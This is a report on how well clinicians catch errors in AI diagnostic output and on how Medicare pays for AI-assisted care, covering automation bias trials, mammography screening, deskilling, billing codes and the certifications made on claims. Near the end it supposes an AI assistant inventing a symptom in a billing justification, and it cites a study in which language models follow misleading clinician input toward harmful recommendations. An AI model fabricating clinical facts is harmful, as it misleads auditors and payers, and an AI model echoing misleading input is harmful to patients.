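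Training doctors to use AI seems an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a mid-2025 trial in Pakistan in which all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

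The researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations given to half the doctors. Those doctors averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The course clearly didn't fully protect them from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

The most informative study so far measured all three rates. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors 16 multiple-choice questions each. Doctors answered each question, saw the software's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. The study used mistakes the software made on its own rather than planted ones.

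Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. In the 48 cases where the doctor had been right and the software wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 31 times (64.6%). Doctors did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the software's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to support it.

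According to the published counts, the software was right in 644 of 736 decisions (87.5%), so the doctors did better with it than without it but worse than if they had copied every answer. They ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases the software got wrong (34%). They ended up with the wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases it got right (about 10%), mostly because they stuck with their own first answer.

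*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a trial of 92 doctors in which those using GPT-4 made better treatment decisions but took longer, and didn't clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a similar result from a 2026 diagnostic trial by Everett and colleagues, in which clinicians using AI did better than those using conventional resources, but not reliably better than the AI alone.

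Most of these trials give doctors and software the same written facts, which favours the software. In a clinic, the doctor can also examine the patient, notice that she is confused, or remember that she never takes her tablets. A human reviewer is probably most useful in these situations, which written cases mostly leave out.

### What review does to 1,000 cases

Suppose software handles 1,000 cases and gets 10% of them wrong. A clinician reviews every case, catches 40% of the mistakes and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct outputs. The 40% is between the catch rate in the dermatology study and the catch rate of the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment. The 5% is half the rate of wrong overrides in the dermatology study.

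The software gets 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong. The clinician fixes 40 of these mistakes and leaves 60, but also wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 correct outputs. That makes 105 wrong results, five more than without the review. The table keeps the catch rate at 40% and varies the software's error rate, the wrong-override rate, or both.

| Software errors per 1,000 | Wrong-override rate | Errors left after review | Correct outputs spoiled | Total wrong |
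|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| 100 | 2% | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| 10 | 2% | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Review lowers the total number of errors only if the clinician corrects more wrong outputs than they wrongly override. If *e* is the software's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrong-override rate, then *c* × *e* must be greater than *w* × (1 − *e*). At a 10% error rate and a 40% catch rate, the clinician can wrongly override up to about 4.4% of correct outputs before review adds more errors than it removes. At a 1% error rate with the same catch rate, the limit is about 0.4%.

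More accurate software makes a reviewer harder to justify by this count. The dermatology doctors used a system running on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model. The same system running on GPT-5 answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly, so a reviewer would have fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers to wrongly change.

Some mistakes are more harmful than others, however. A patient may have to make a phone call if a doctor wrongly stops a routine prescription renewal, but may bleed if the doctor misses a renewal that should have been stopped. A hospital could reasonably accept 20 needless calls to prevent four serious injuries, even though total errors would rise. It should weigh the two kinds of error separately, and perhaps make it easier for reviewers to stop an action than to start one.

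### Rare errors, time pressure and order of reading

Catch rates measured in an experiment may not hold in a clinic. Researchers usually plant many errors so that they have enough to measure a catch rate. In the clinic, a doctor might see a hundred correct outputs in a row, which may build trust in the software, as the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment seem to have done. Rare errors are therefore probably harder to catch, although missing most of them may still do little harm in total.

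There is less direct evidence on time pressure. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, and the FDA already assumes that clinicians may not have time to check the software when a decision is urgent. But the doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case and still followed bad advice, so time alone isn't enough for doctors to catch mistakes. Some errors are also slow to check, because a doctor may have to repeat most of the reasoning to verify a proposed diagnosis. Sánchez suggests that this is why software has helped more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the explanation.

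A clinician who sees the software's answer first may anchor on it, and software that sees the clinician's opinion first may defer to it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes simulations of 61 cases, each run 20 times, in which researchers gave language models either expert or misleading input from a clinician. Expert input moved the models toward accurate recommendations and misleading input moved them toward harmful ones, so a second opinion from software that has read the first is not independent.

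### What happens in ordinary clinics

Evidence from practice is patchier and mixed. Computers have interpreted heart tracings for decades. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in about a quarter of cases. They caught mistakes at a much better rate than in the mammography experiment, but 10% of the patients still received unnecessary drugs.

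Clinicians may also fail to notice that a product performs badly overall. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez recounts that when researchers tested it across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A nurse can correctly dismiss a false alarm, but neither nurses nor doctors can tell from one patient at a time how many cases the software failed to flag.

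*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, reports a more reassuring result. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers took this as strong evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's text. The result does suggest that wholesale copying was rare, but it is weaker evidence of how often doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes, since a doctor can accept one wrong suggestion without changing the general pattern of the notes.

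### Mammography screening in Sweden

The best evidence that people and software can share work safely comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden. In the control arm, two radiologists read every screening mammogram, as is standard. In the other arm, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those at low or intermediate risk, about 90% of the total, and two read those at high risk. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

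*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for the trial's 105,934 randomly assigned women. It focused mainly on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The table combines these results with Sánchez's account of an earlier analysis of the same women.

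| | Software and radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of other women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen-reading workload | 44% lower | |

The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20% in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with the software, and the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, just inside the limit. The trial therefore supports the claim that the new arrangement is no worse on interval cancers, but it doesn't prove that it is better.

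The software arm found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists would probably have found some of the extra cancers at the next screening round, and others might never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). MASAI didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

Automation bias may still have led readers to miss some cancers in the MASAI trial. In a British study, ten readers examined 60 scans with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. They also looked less at the places where those cancers were, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers had chosen cases in which the software often failed. In MASAI, the total number of cancers found went up, so any such loss was evidently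 smaller than the gain from cancers the software pointed out.

Weaker studies from other countries found similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that Denmark's programme found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI, up from 7.0, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. PRAIM, the German study described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covered 463,094 women and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither study randomly assigned women, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

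*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, treats the workload saving as something each programme sets by choosing the risk score above which two people read a scan. It also found that recall rates, the share of women called back for more tests, fell in some programmes and rose in others, apparently depending on that threshold and on how readers settled disagreements.

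MASAI tested whether software can decide which scans warrant a second radiologist. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial didn't test autonomous reading. MASAI supports the view that the amount of human work should vary with the case. American clinics would save less time with this approach, since one radiologist usually reads each mammogram there already.

### Whether clinicians lose the skill to check

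A reviewer who relies on software for years may become worse at working without it. The best-studied example is colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible polyps on the video while a doctor examines the bowel. The software usually helps in trials. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 44.7% of patients with such software and 36.7% without it.

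Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI software. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. The decline is worrying because it happened quickly and among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 procedures.

The evidence is weaker than the headlines suggested. Zhou notes that the before and after groups of patients differed in sex and sedation, and that the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, didn't change. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also cautioned against concluding that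 AI alone had caused the decline.

A Norwegian trial later found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

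| | Before | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse between the first and last phases, and three got better.

The two studies may both be right. Doctors in Poland were switching between procedures with and without the software, while those in Norway had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using the software. That would do little to help a hospital that uses it permanently and needs its doctors to notice when it fails. The Norwegian trial was small in its last phase, when some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures.

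### Remedies

The most popular proposal is to have clinicians decide before they see the software's answer. The dermatology study used this order, and doctors still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the software was wrong. Everett and colleagues compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved on conventional resources, and *AI Consilium* doesn't report that either order was better. Deciding first does at least leave a record of what the clinician thought, which an auditor needs to calculate a catch rate.

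A stricter version keeps the clinicians' and the software's readings separate until both are finished. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the software's score was high enough, the scan went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This combination did better than ordinary double reading. The design protects against automation bias in the first reading but saves no radiologist time.

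Dratsch suggested showing users the software's confidence in each output so that they look harder at doubtful ones, but his experiment didn't test this. Sánchez cites a review that recommends explicit uncertainty over persuasive explanations, but it is a design recommendation, not a measured improvement. The method also depends on the software reporting low confidence when it is wrong. If it reports high confidence in wrong outputs, users would look less closely at its worst errors.

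Showing doctors explanations and sources has helped less than supporters hoped. In the respiratory failure trial, explanations barely reduced the harm from a biased model. In the dermatology study, sources helped doctors accept correct answers but made wrong ones more convincing. Software that checks whether a source supports the answer before showing it might keep the benefit, though that study didn't test this approach.

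Experience in the task seems to protect people somewhat. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment were misled least. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with written breast-imaging cases, residents with more training were also less easily misled. These findings support the AMA's wish for a reviewer who could do the job unaided more than they support letting any licensed person review any output.

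### A study that could settle it

Nobody has directly compared the main arrangements on ordinary patients, using software that makes mistakes at its usual rate. A good trial would randomly assign cases to a clinician alone, to software followed by a clinician's review, or to a clinician who decides first and then sees the software's output. Researchers would record the first opinion, the software's output and the final decision for each case. Independent experts who had seen none of these would establish the right answer, as the reading centre did in the retinal screening trial.

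Such a trial would have to be large. If software is wrong 1% of the time, 10,000 cases contain about 100 mistakes, enough to estimate a catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points. MASAI recruited ten times as many women, so a trial of this size is feasible for screening, but would be hard to run for rare diseases. Researchers would also have to follow patients long enough to find the errors that everyone missed, and occasionally test clinicians without the software to see whether their skills had declined.

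A trial arm in which the software acts alone would be unethical for many tasks until its error rate is known. Researchers can instead run the software silently on the patients whom clinicians treat alone, and compare its recorded answers with the independent verdict. That would show whether the reviewer improves on the software, but not how patients behave when no doctor is involved, such as whether they mention a new symptom to a chatbot.

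## What Medicare pays for when software does part of the work

Medicare pays the same fee for reading a scan whether or not the reader catches the software's mistakes. CMS sets prices by the resources a service typically uses, and for many services the main resource is the clinician's work. Software uses few of the resources CMS counts, which makes it hard to price.

### The price formula

Each service on the Physician Fee Schedule has three kinds of relative value unit (RVU). Work RVUs reflect the physician's time, skill and effort. Practice expense RVUs cover staff, supplies, equipment and overheads such as rent, and malpractice RVUs cover liability insurance. CMS adjusts each for local costs with a geographic index, adds them up and multiplies the total by a dollar amount called the conversion factor:

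Payment = (work RVU × work index + practice expense RVU × practice expense index + malpractice RVU × malpractice index) × conversion factor

The 2027 conversion factor is $32.63 for most physicians, down 2.31% from $33.40, according to Kent's *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*. Physicians in certain payment models that make them accountable for cost and quality have a factor of $32.95. The decrease has little to do with software. Congress raised the factor by 2.5% for 2026 only, and CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) lists a statutory increase of 0.25% for 2027. Those two changes alone would give about $32.67. CMS also adjusts the factor when it changes the RVUs of particular services, which probably accounts for the remaining few cents.

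Suppose a doctor's interpretation of a test has 1.0 work RVUs, 0.4 practice expense RVUs and 0.1 malpractice RVUs, in a place where every index is 1. (These figures are invented.) Medicare would pay 1.5 × $32.63, or $48.95. If software did the whole interpretation, the work RVUs would fall to zero and the payment would fall by $32.63, or two thirds. The rest would probably shrink too, because CMS assigns overhead to each service partly based on its work RVUs.

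Software that only speeds up the doctor does not reduce the fee at first. Medicare bases the fee on the typical service, so a radiologist who reads a scan in half the usual time collects the full amount until CMS lowers the RVUs. A practice can therefore profit from assistive software even without a separate payment for it, but it loses the reader's fee if software replaces the reader.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes a mismatch in which much of the value of medical AI comes from reducing or replacing physician interpretation, while physician work remains the largest driver of payment. CMS agrees, acknowledging in its 2027 proposals that it had not designed its payment systems for technologies whose value comes from scalable algorithms.

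### One retinal photograph, three codes

The clearest example is retinal photography of diabetic patients in a clinic. The AMA has three CPT codes for it, which differ by who or what reads the image.

| CPT code | Who reads the photograph | Physician work in the price |
|---|---|---|
| 92227 | Clinical staff at another site | None |
| 92228 | A physician or other qualified professional at another site | Yes |
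| 92229 | Software, during the visit | None |

The dollar amounts vary by year and place, and CMS publishes them in its online fee schedule look-up tool. Medicare pays for physician work only under 92228. The other two codes cover practice expense and a small amount of malpractice insurance expense, so their payment rates depend on which of the clinic's costs CMS agrees to count.

Under CPT's instructions, practices may not report 92229 together with either of the other codes, so a clinic that asks an eye specialist to check the software's reading gets no second fee. The main risk of relying on the software alone is missed disease, and this rule gives clinics a financial reason not to check for it.

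CMS found 92229 hard to price. The committee of physicians that advises it on relative values recommended counting the $25 a clinic would pay the software company for each analysis. In its 2021 fee schedule, CMS declined to include the $25 as a direct cost and left the price to its regional contractors. A year later it set a national price by "crosswalk", copying the value of an existing service that seems to use similar resources. According to Wilson Sonsini, it chose 92325, a code for modifying a contact lens.

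CMS reasoned that software fees resemble rent or administration, which it treats as overhead and spreads across services by formula. It counts an item as a direct cost only when it can attribute the item to a particular service, as with a bandage or a nurse's time. But a clinic that pays $25 for each reading can trace that fee to one patient as easily as it can trace the cost of a $25 test strip, so the advisory committee seems to have had the better argument on this point.

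A stronger defence of the refusal is that a company sets its own per-use fee, and each additional use of the software costs it very little. If Medicare covered whatever fee the company chose, the company could raise the fee and Medicare would pay more. The maker of a test strip also sets its own price, but competing strips and the cost of making them limit how far that price can rise.

CMS built much of the overhead formula on surveys of practice costs from 2007 or earlier, before clinics used software of this kind. In July 2026 it proposed to phase out part of the method that ties each specialty's total to those surveys, as one step in a longer move towards cost data that it can audit and update. Newer data might show how much practices spend on software. But unless CMS also changed what it treats as overhead, the formula would still spread that spending over all of a practice's services,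 and a clinic that paid a software fee for each of a thousand retinal screenings would not recover all of those fees.

### The efficiency cut of 2026

CMS has begun to adjust payment for some of the time physicians save on services they still perform. In 2026 it cut work RVUs by 2.5% for most services that aren't defined by time, reasoning that physicians deliver them faster as they gain experience, technology advances and operations improve. According to Holland & Knight (2025), CMS calculated the cut by adding up five years of the productivity adjustment in the Medicare Economic Index, a measure of the cost of running a practice.

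CMS exempted office visits, care management, behavioural health, services on Medicare's telehealth list, some maternity codes and services new in 2026 from the adjustment. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Dive Into the 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (2025), the exemption for new services covers only new permanent codes, not old codes that CMS revalued that year. CMS plans to apply a new adjustment every three years.

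The first cut is small. It lowers an interpretation's work RVUs from 1.0 to 0.975, which costs the physician about 82 cents at the 2027 conversion factor. If CMS repeated the 2.5% cut in 2029, 2032 and 2035, the total reduction in work RVUs would be 9.6%, although later cuts may be larger or smaller.

CMS applies this percentage without measuring whether a given service has become faster. Some services have. In the Swedish mammography trial, screening with software cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. But doctors who used GPT-4 to make treatment decisions took longer than those who didn't, and a doctor who checks software's output carefully may save no time. A uniform cut lowers that doctor's pay for the same effort.

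AI scribes save time mainly on office visits, which are exempt from the adjustment. Autonomous reading has no work RVUs, so cutting work RVUs can't directly lower its price. The adjustment therefore reduces what Medicare pays people to read tests but leaves the price of autonomous reading roughly where it was. Each adjustment slightly narrows the gap between the two prices, although CMS did not present the policy as a way to encourage automation.

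### Software as a Medical Service

In July 2026, CMS proposed a more direct approach for hospitals. It would create a category called Software as a Medical Service (SaMS) for software that supports clinical decisions through algorithmic analysis. The name replaces "Software as a Service", which people confused with cloud computing. The category excludes prescription digital therapeutics, which are apps that treat a condition, and remote monitoring, which has its own billing rules.

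CMS listed 36 billing codes for the category. They include AI analysis of retinal images, estimates of blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, measurements from brain MRI, risk scores from ECGs and predictions of fracture risk. The list spans the three classes in Appendix S. The hospital could bill for software that estimates blood flow, which a cardiologist has to interpret, and for autonomous retinal screening, in which nobody interprets the photographs. The cardiologist would bill separately under the fee schedule for any professional work included in the code.

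Of the 36 codes, 21 were in ordinary clinical payment groups, and CMS proposed to move them to New Technology groups with rates close to what hospitals received in 2026. Codes already in New Technology groups would stay there. Auble (2026), in a post for the law firm Reed Smith, notes two exceptions. Software that Medicare pays for only when the hospital provides it without certain other services would keep its existing treatment, and software with no separate payment in 2026 would still have none.

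The American College of Radiology's *CY2027 HOPPS Proposed Rule ACR Detailed Summary* describes a proposed change for code C8001, which covers software that marks out anatomy on a scan in three dimensions before an operation. CMS proposed to move the code from its clinical group to a New Technology group at $150.50, the midpoint of a band from $101 to $200. The proposed 2027 rate for the clinical group was $146.93, so the hospital would gain less than $4. According to the same summary, CMS proposed to put two new codes for similar work, creating digital 3D models of anatomy, in that clinical group, outside SaMS.

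The payment category would also have its own status indicator, O1, a short code that Medicare's contractors use to determine whether and how to pay for an outpatient service. O1 would work like the existing indicator S, under which the hospital gets the full rate for each service. CMS asked whether it should work like T instead, under which the hospital gets the full rate for the most expensive procedure and half for the others. If a hospital ran three analyses on one scan at $150.50 each, it would receive $451.50 under S and $301 under T.

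CMS raised the question because it worries about claims that list several software codes and about the different ways hospitals pay for software, including subscriptions, licences and fees per use. The discount makes sense if one subscription covers all three programs. But if the hospital owes three companies a fee for each analysis, half the rate may not cover those fees.

#### Algorithms leaving the laboratory schedule

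Medicare pays for laboratory tests under a separate price list, the Clinical Laboratory Fee Schedule, and only if a laboratory certified under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) performs them. Some codes on that list cover algorithms that analyse data a laboratory has already produced, for example by reanalysing a patient's genetic sequence or reviewing a digital pathology slide with AI.

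CMS proposed to take ten of these codes off the laboratory list and have hospitals bill them in New Technology groups. Under the physician fee schedule, regional contractors would set the price, so practices in different states might be paid different amounts for the same analysis. CMS argued that running an algorithm on existing data doesn't require a certified laboratory, and that an algorithmic analysis should be treated the same whether it starts from a scan or a blood test.

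The consistency is appealing, but it changes who is responsible for the result. CLIA requires a laboratory to have a qualified director who is responsible for its quality, so a test paid under the laboratory schedule comes with that oversight. A New Technology group sets a price but doesn't require an equivalent person. The hospital would have to assign someone, and the price is the same whether or not it does.

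#### How much the change amounts to

Wilson Sonsini calls the proposal CMS's first effort to pay for clinical software as its own category, but stresses that it does not create a single payment for medical AI. Each code describes a particular service, and Medicare already paid for most of them. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) calls the policy "a structured holding pen" because CMS has concluded that the clinical groups fit software badly but has not chosen a permanent payment method. The new groups and the O1 label would let CMS track claims while it decides.

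The American College of Cardiology supported the move to New Technology groups in its comments (Paone, 2026, *American College of Cardiology comments on CMS 2027 OPPS and ASC*). Its support was predictable because its members use several of the listed programs.

### What the final rules settled

CMS released the final physician fee schedule on 4 November 2026. It set the lower conversion factor, and providers complained that the cuts would further destabilise the sector (Halleman, 2026, *Medicare finalizes physician pay cut for 2027*). CMS also softened some of its July proposals. It had proposed paying half price for the cheaper service when a doctor bills a visit and certain procedures on the same day, but settled on 80% of the price for procedures with no follow-up period. It also delayed a restriction on outsourced staff in remote monitoring until 2029, according to the National Law Review's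 *CMS Finalizes Remote Monitoring Guardrails for 2027*.

The final outpatient rule for 2027 did use New Technology groups for software. Vektor Medical announced that CMS had assigned one to code 0897T from 1 January 2027. Hospitals use this code for the company's vMap, which uses an ordinary 12-lead ECG to work out where in the heart an abnormal rhythm starts. Doctors use this information to plan an ablation, which destroys the tissue causing the rhythm. Medicare could previously fold the cost of vMap into its payment for the ablation. Now the hospital can get a separate payment for vMap even when it also performs the ablation.

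This is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't report patients' results. Vektor had recently finished enrolling patients in a randomised trial, so Medicare will start paying separately for the software before that trial has shown whether it improves ablation. New Technology groups are meant for services this new, so the payment doesn't show that the software benefits patients.

One code's assignment also doesn't prove that CMS adopted the whole July package, with all 36 codes, the O1 indicator and the ten laboratory codes. A hospital that plans to bill for a program can check its code's payment group and status indicator in Addendum B of the final outpatient rule. It should check each year, because a New Technology assignment is temporary.

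### Device status and separate payment

Decision support software can avoid FDA device regulation if it meets four criteria, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. But its maker then usually can't expect separate payment, because Medicare pays for the doctor's visit and treats the software as part of it.

If the doctor heeds the earlier alert about metronidazole and warfarin and changes the prescription, Medicare pays for the visit at a level that depends on either its total time or how complex the doctor's decisions were. The software does not appear on the claim, and the practice pays for it out of the visit fee or as part of its records system.

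Medicare pays the clinician for deciding, which has some logic because the clinician's role in the decision exempts the software from regulation. But the payment doesn't always reflect how much the clinician checked. A doctor who bills by time can count the minutes spent reading the sources behind a recommendation, while one who bills by complexity gets the same fee whether or not they read them.

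By contrast, most software that Medicare pays for separately is a device because it analyses a scan or a heart tracing. Its maker has more to do before selling it, and FDA clearance doesn't guarantee payment. Shumaker warns that a tool can also qualify for one of the AMA's proposed algorithm codes but lack the FDA clearance required to market it lawfully.

The division isn't absolute. Some of the ten laboratory algorithms may be part of laboratories' own tests, which are largely outside FDA review. Wilson Sonsini also lists SaMS among the possible payment routes for non-device decision support, alongside visits and care management. A program that turned a patient's records into a risk score might be paid for as SaMS if it had its own code. Most assistants that answer doctors' questions have no such code, and it would be hard to write one because they do something different with every question.

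#### The Health Tech Investment Act

The Health Tech Investment Act, a bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich introduced in April 2025, would sharpen the division by requiring Medicare to put "algorithm-based healthcare services" in New Technology groups. CMS would choose the group using cost data from the manufacturer and would have to keep the service there for at least five years.

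As drafted, the Act covers only services delivered through a device that the FDA has cleared or approved. Decision support that meets the four criteria would therefore not be covered. The restriction gives Medicare some assurance that a regulator has examined what it pays for. It also gives companies a reason to design products that analyse images and signals, and to seek clearance, even where a simpler tool that shows the doctor the basis for its recommendations would work as well.

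The five-year guarantee would help a small company raise money, because investors could predict its income. But Medicare would be unable to correct a price that proved too high. CMS proposed in July to revalue remote monitoring partly because devices seemed to cost less than it had first estimated, and software prices may fall faster than device prices. By late July 2026, neither the Senate bill nor its House counterpart had left committee. Both will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress acts.

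### Paying for each use

The debate over a permanent payment method is about what Medicare should buy. Software companies and the sponsors of the Health Tech Investment Act want a payment each time the software is used on a patient's case. The physicians' committee that recommended the $25 fee for retinal analysis took a similar view of that service. The best argument for paying per use is that clinics won't buy software that loses money. A primary care office that screens diabetic patients needs some payment to cover the camera, the staff and the software.

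In its June 2024 report, MedPAC raised the concern that paying separately for software leads to overuse. It generally prefers that Medicare pay one rate for a group of related services, because a hospital then gains from buying software only if the software saves money or improves care enough to justify the cost.

Suppose a hospital pays a company a flat $100,000 a year for an analysis program. At the proposed rate of $150.50 per use, the hospital breaks even after 665 uses, and nearly all the income from later uses is profit. If the hospital pays the company $120 per use instead, it earns $30.50 each time. Either arrangement rewards the hospital for running the program on patients who are unlikely to benefit. This is less of a concern for retinal screening, where guidelines specify who needs a test and how often, than for a program that can run on any chest scan already in the archive.

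Packaging, by contrast, can discourage hospitals from buying software that would be good value for Medicare as a whole. A hospital that gets one rate for an ablation must pay for the mapping software out of that rate, even if the benefit is a lower chance that the patient needs a second ablation years later.

### Paying for the clinician's time

The nurses' groups that oppose the AMA's proposed algorithm codes want insurers to pay for the people who work with the software as well as the software itself. Epstein Becker Green similarly suggests that Medicare might recognise the extra clinical work.

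This approach fits the evidence that review takes work and that hurried review is unlikely to catch many errors. CMS already bases some payments on time. For remote monitoring, it pays partly for the minutes staff spend on a patient's readings, and in July it proposed separate codes for the time a practitioner personally spends on advance care planning and the time staff spend on it. A similar code for checking AI output would at least record the reviewer's part on a claim.

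Paying clinicians by the minute to review software output would be easy to abuse. A clinician can record ten minutes of review after glancing at a screen, and an auditor would struggle to prove otherwise. It also rewards slow reviewers over skilled ones and encourages practices to review output that doesn't need it. It doesn't help with autonomous retinal screening, because no clinician spends time making the diagnosis.

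### Paying for results

The third approach is to pay for the patient's improvement and let the provider decide how to divide the work. CMS's Innovation Center, which tests new ways of paying, announced a ten-year test of this approach in December 2025, with the first performance period beginning in July 2026. Under the model, called ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), participating organisations use technology to manage long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic muscle and joint pain, and depression. They receive recurring payments, but get the full amount only if enough of their patients reach measurable goals, such as lower blood pressure.

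ACCESS requires an organisation to designate a physician as clinical director to oversee care, but it doesn't require a clinician to approve each output as a condition of payment. This is closer to a human on the loop. The organisation can use doctors, nurses, apps or a mixture, subject to state law. In a companion pilot, TEMPO, the FDA may choose not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale, for certain digital devices used in ACCESS while their makers collect data. Software can therefore earn money for a provider without its own billing code and, in some cases, without FDA authorisation.

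Paying for results removes the incentive to run software more often than necessary. It works best when the result appears soon and is easy to measure. Blood pressure changes within months, but blindness from diabetes takes years to develop, so it would be hard for Medicare to base payment for retinal screening on how many patients keep their sight. Medicare could instead base payment on the share of diabetic patients who complete an eye examination, a measure on which AI screening did well in the trial with young people, but that would reward a step in care rather than the final result.

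Providers can also get paid without helping patients much. Patients often enrol when a reading is unusually high, and the next reading tends to be lower whatever anyone does. Providers can favour patients who are likely to improve. Medicare needs a comparison group, or goals strict enough to account for both effects, to know whether the care it paid for helped.

Paying for results is also a poor safeguard against rare harm. If software gives dangerous advice to one patient in a thousand, the provider's average blood pressure result will barely change, and Medicare will still pay in full. That leaves licensing law, FDA rules and malpractice suits to determine who reviews what.

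### The request on technology in primary care

In primary care, Medicare's visit fee covers most decision support. In July 2026, CMS requested comment on the use of AI and other technology in primary care, including in the Annual Wellness Visit, a yearly appointment at which Medicare patients plan their preventive care. The request didn't change any payment.

Its other topics may matter more for software than the question about technology. CMS asked whether it should raise the value of primary care relative to other services, and whether to pay practices a set amount in advance for each patient instead of a fee for each visit. Under this prospective payment, a practice could keep what it saves when a software assistant answers a patient's question without an appointment. The practice would have no reason to bill for needless software, but it could also save money by giving each doctor more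 patients and less time to check what the assistant had told those patients.

In the meantime, CMS proposed a small reward for using AI. Medicare raises or lowers many clinicians' fees according to their scores in the Merit-based Incentive Payment System, and clinicians can earn credit toward those scores by completing approved improvement activities. The July proposal would have added the use of AI to the list of approved activities. Wilson Sonsini treats the proposal as a sign of CMS's direction more than a payment policy. It would not have paid for the software or for checking its output, and it would have raised clinicians' scores for using AI, which is only loosely related to whether patients do better.

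## What a provider asserts when it bills for AI-assisted care

Medicare pays a claim because the provider has certified certain facts about the care, which are listed on the back of the CMS-1500 form. The provider certifies that the information is true, that the services were medically necessary, and that the claim complies with the payment laws, including the law on kickbacks. It also certifies that the practitioner personally furnished the services, or that an employee did so under the practitioner's direct supervision, unless Medicare permits another arrangement. Practices that bill electronically sign an agreement to submit accurate, complete and truthful claims. The certification doesn't mention software, so a provider can make a false statement about AI-assisted care without referring to AI.

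### Who gave the care, and whether the patient needed it

A clinic that uses software to read a retinal photograph should bill 92229. If it bills 92228, it asserts that a physician or other qualified professional interpreted the image, and the claim is false even if the software's reading was right. A practice makes the same kind of false claim if it bills a chatbot's follow-up conversation as a doctor's telehealth visit.

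Medicare pays only for care that is reasonable and necessary for the patient. For most diagnostic tests, it requires an order from the practitioner who is treating the patient and will use the result. A hospital that sets a program to run on every chest scan may end up billing for analyses that no treating practitioner ordered.

Generative tools create a less visible risk. An AI assistant that drafts the justification for a heart scan might mention chest pain that the patient never reported. An auditor who reads only the note would conclude that the scan was necessary.

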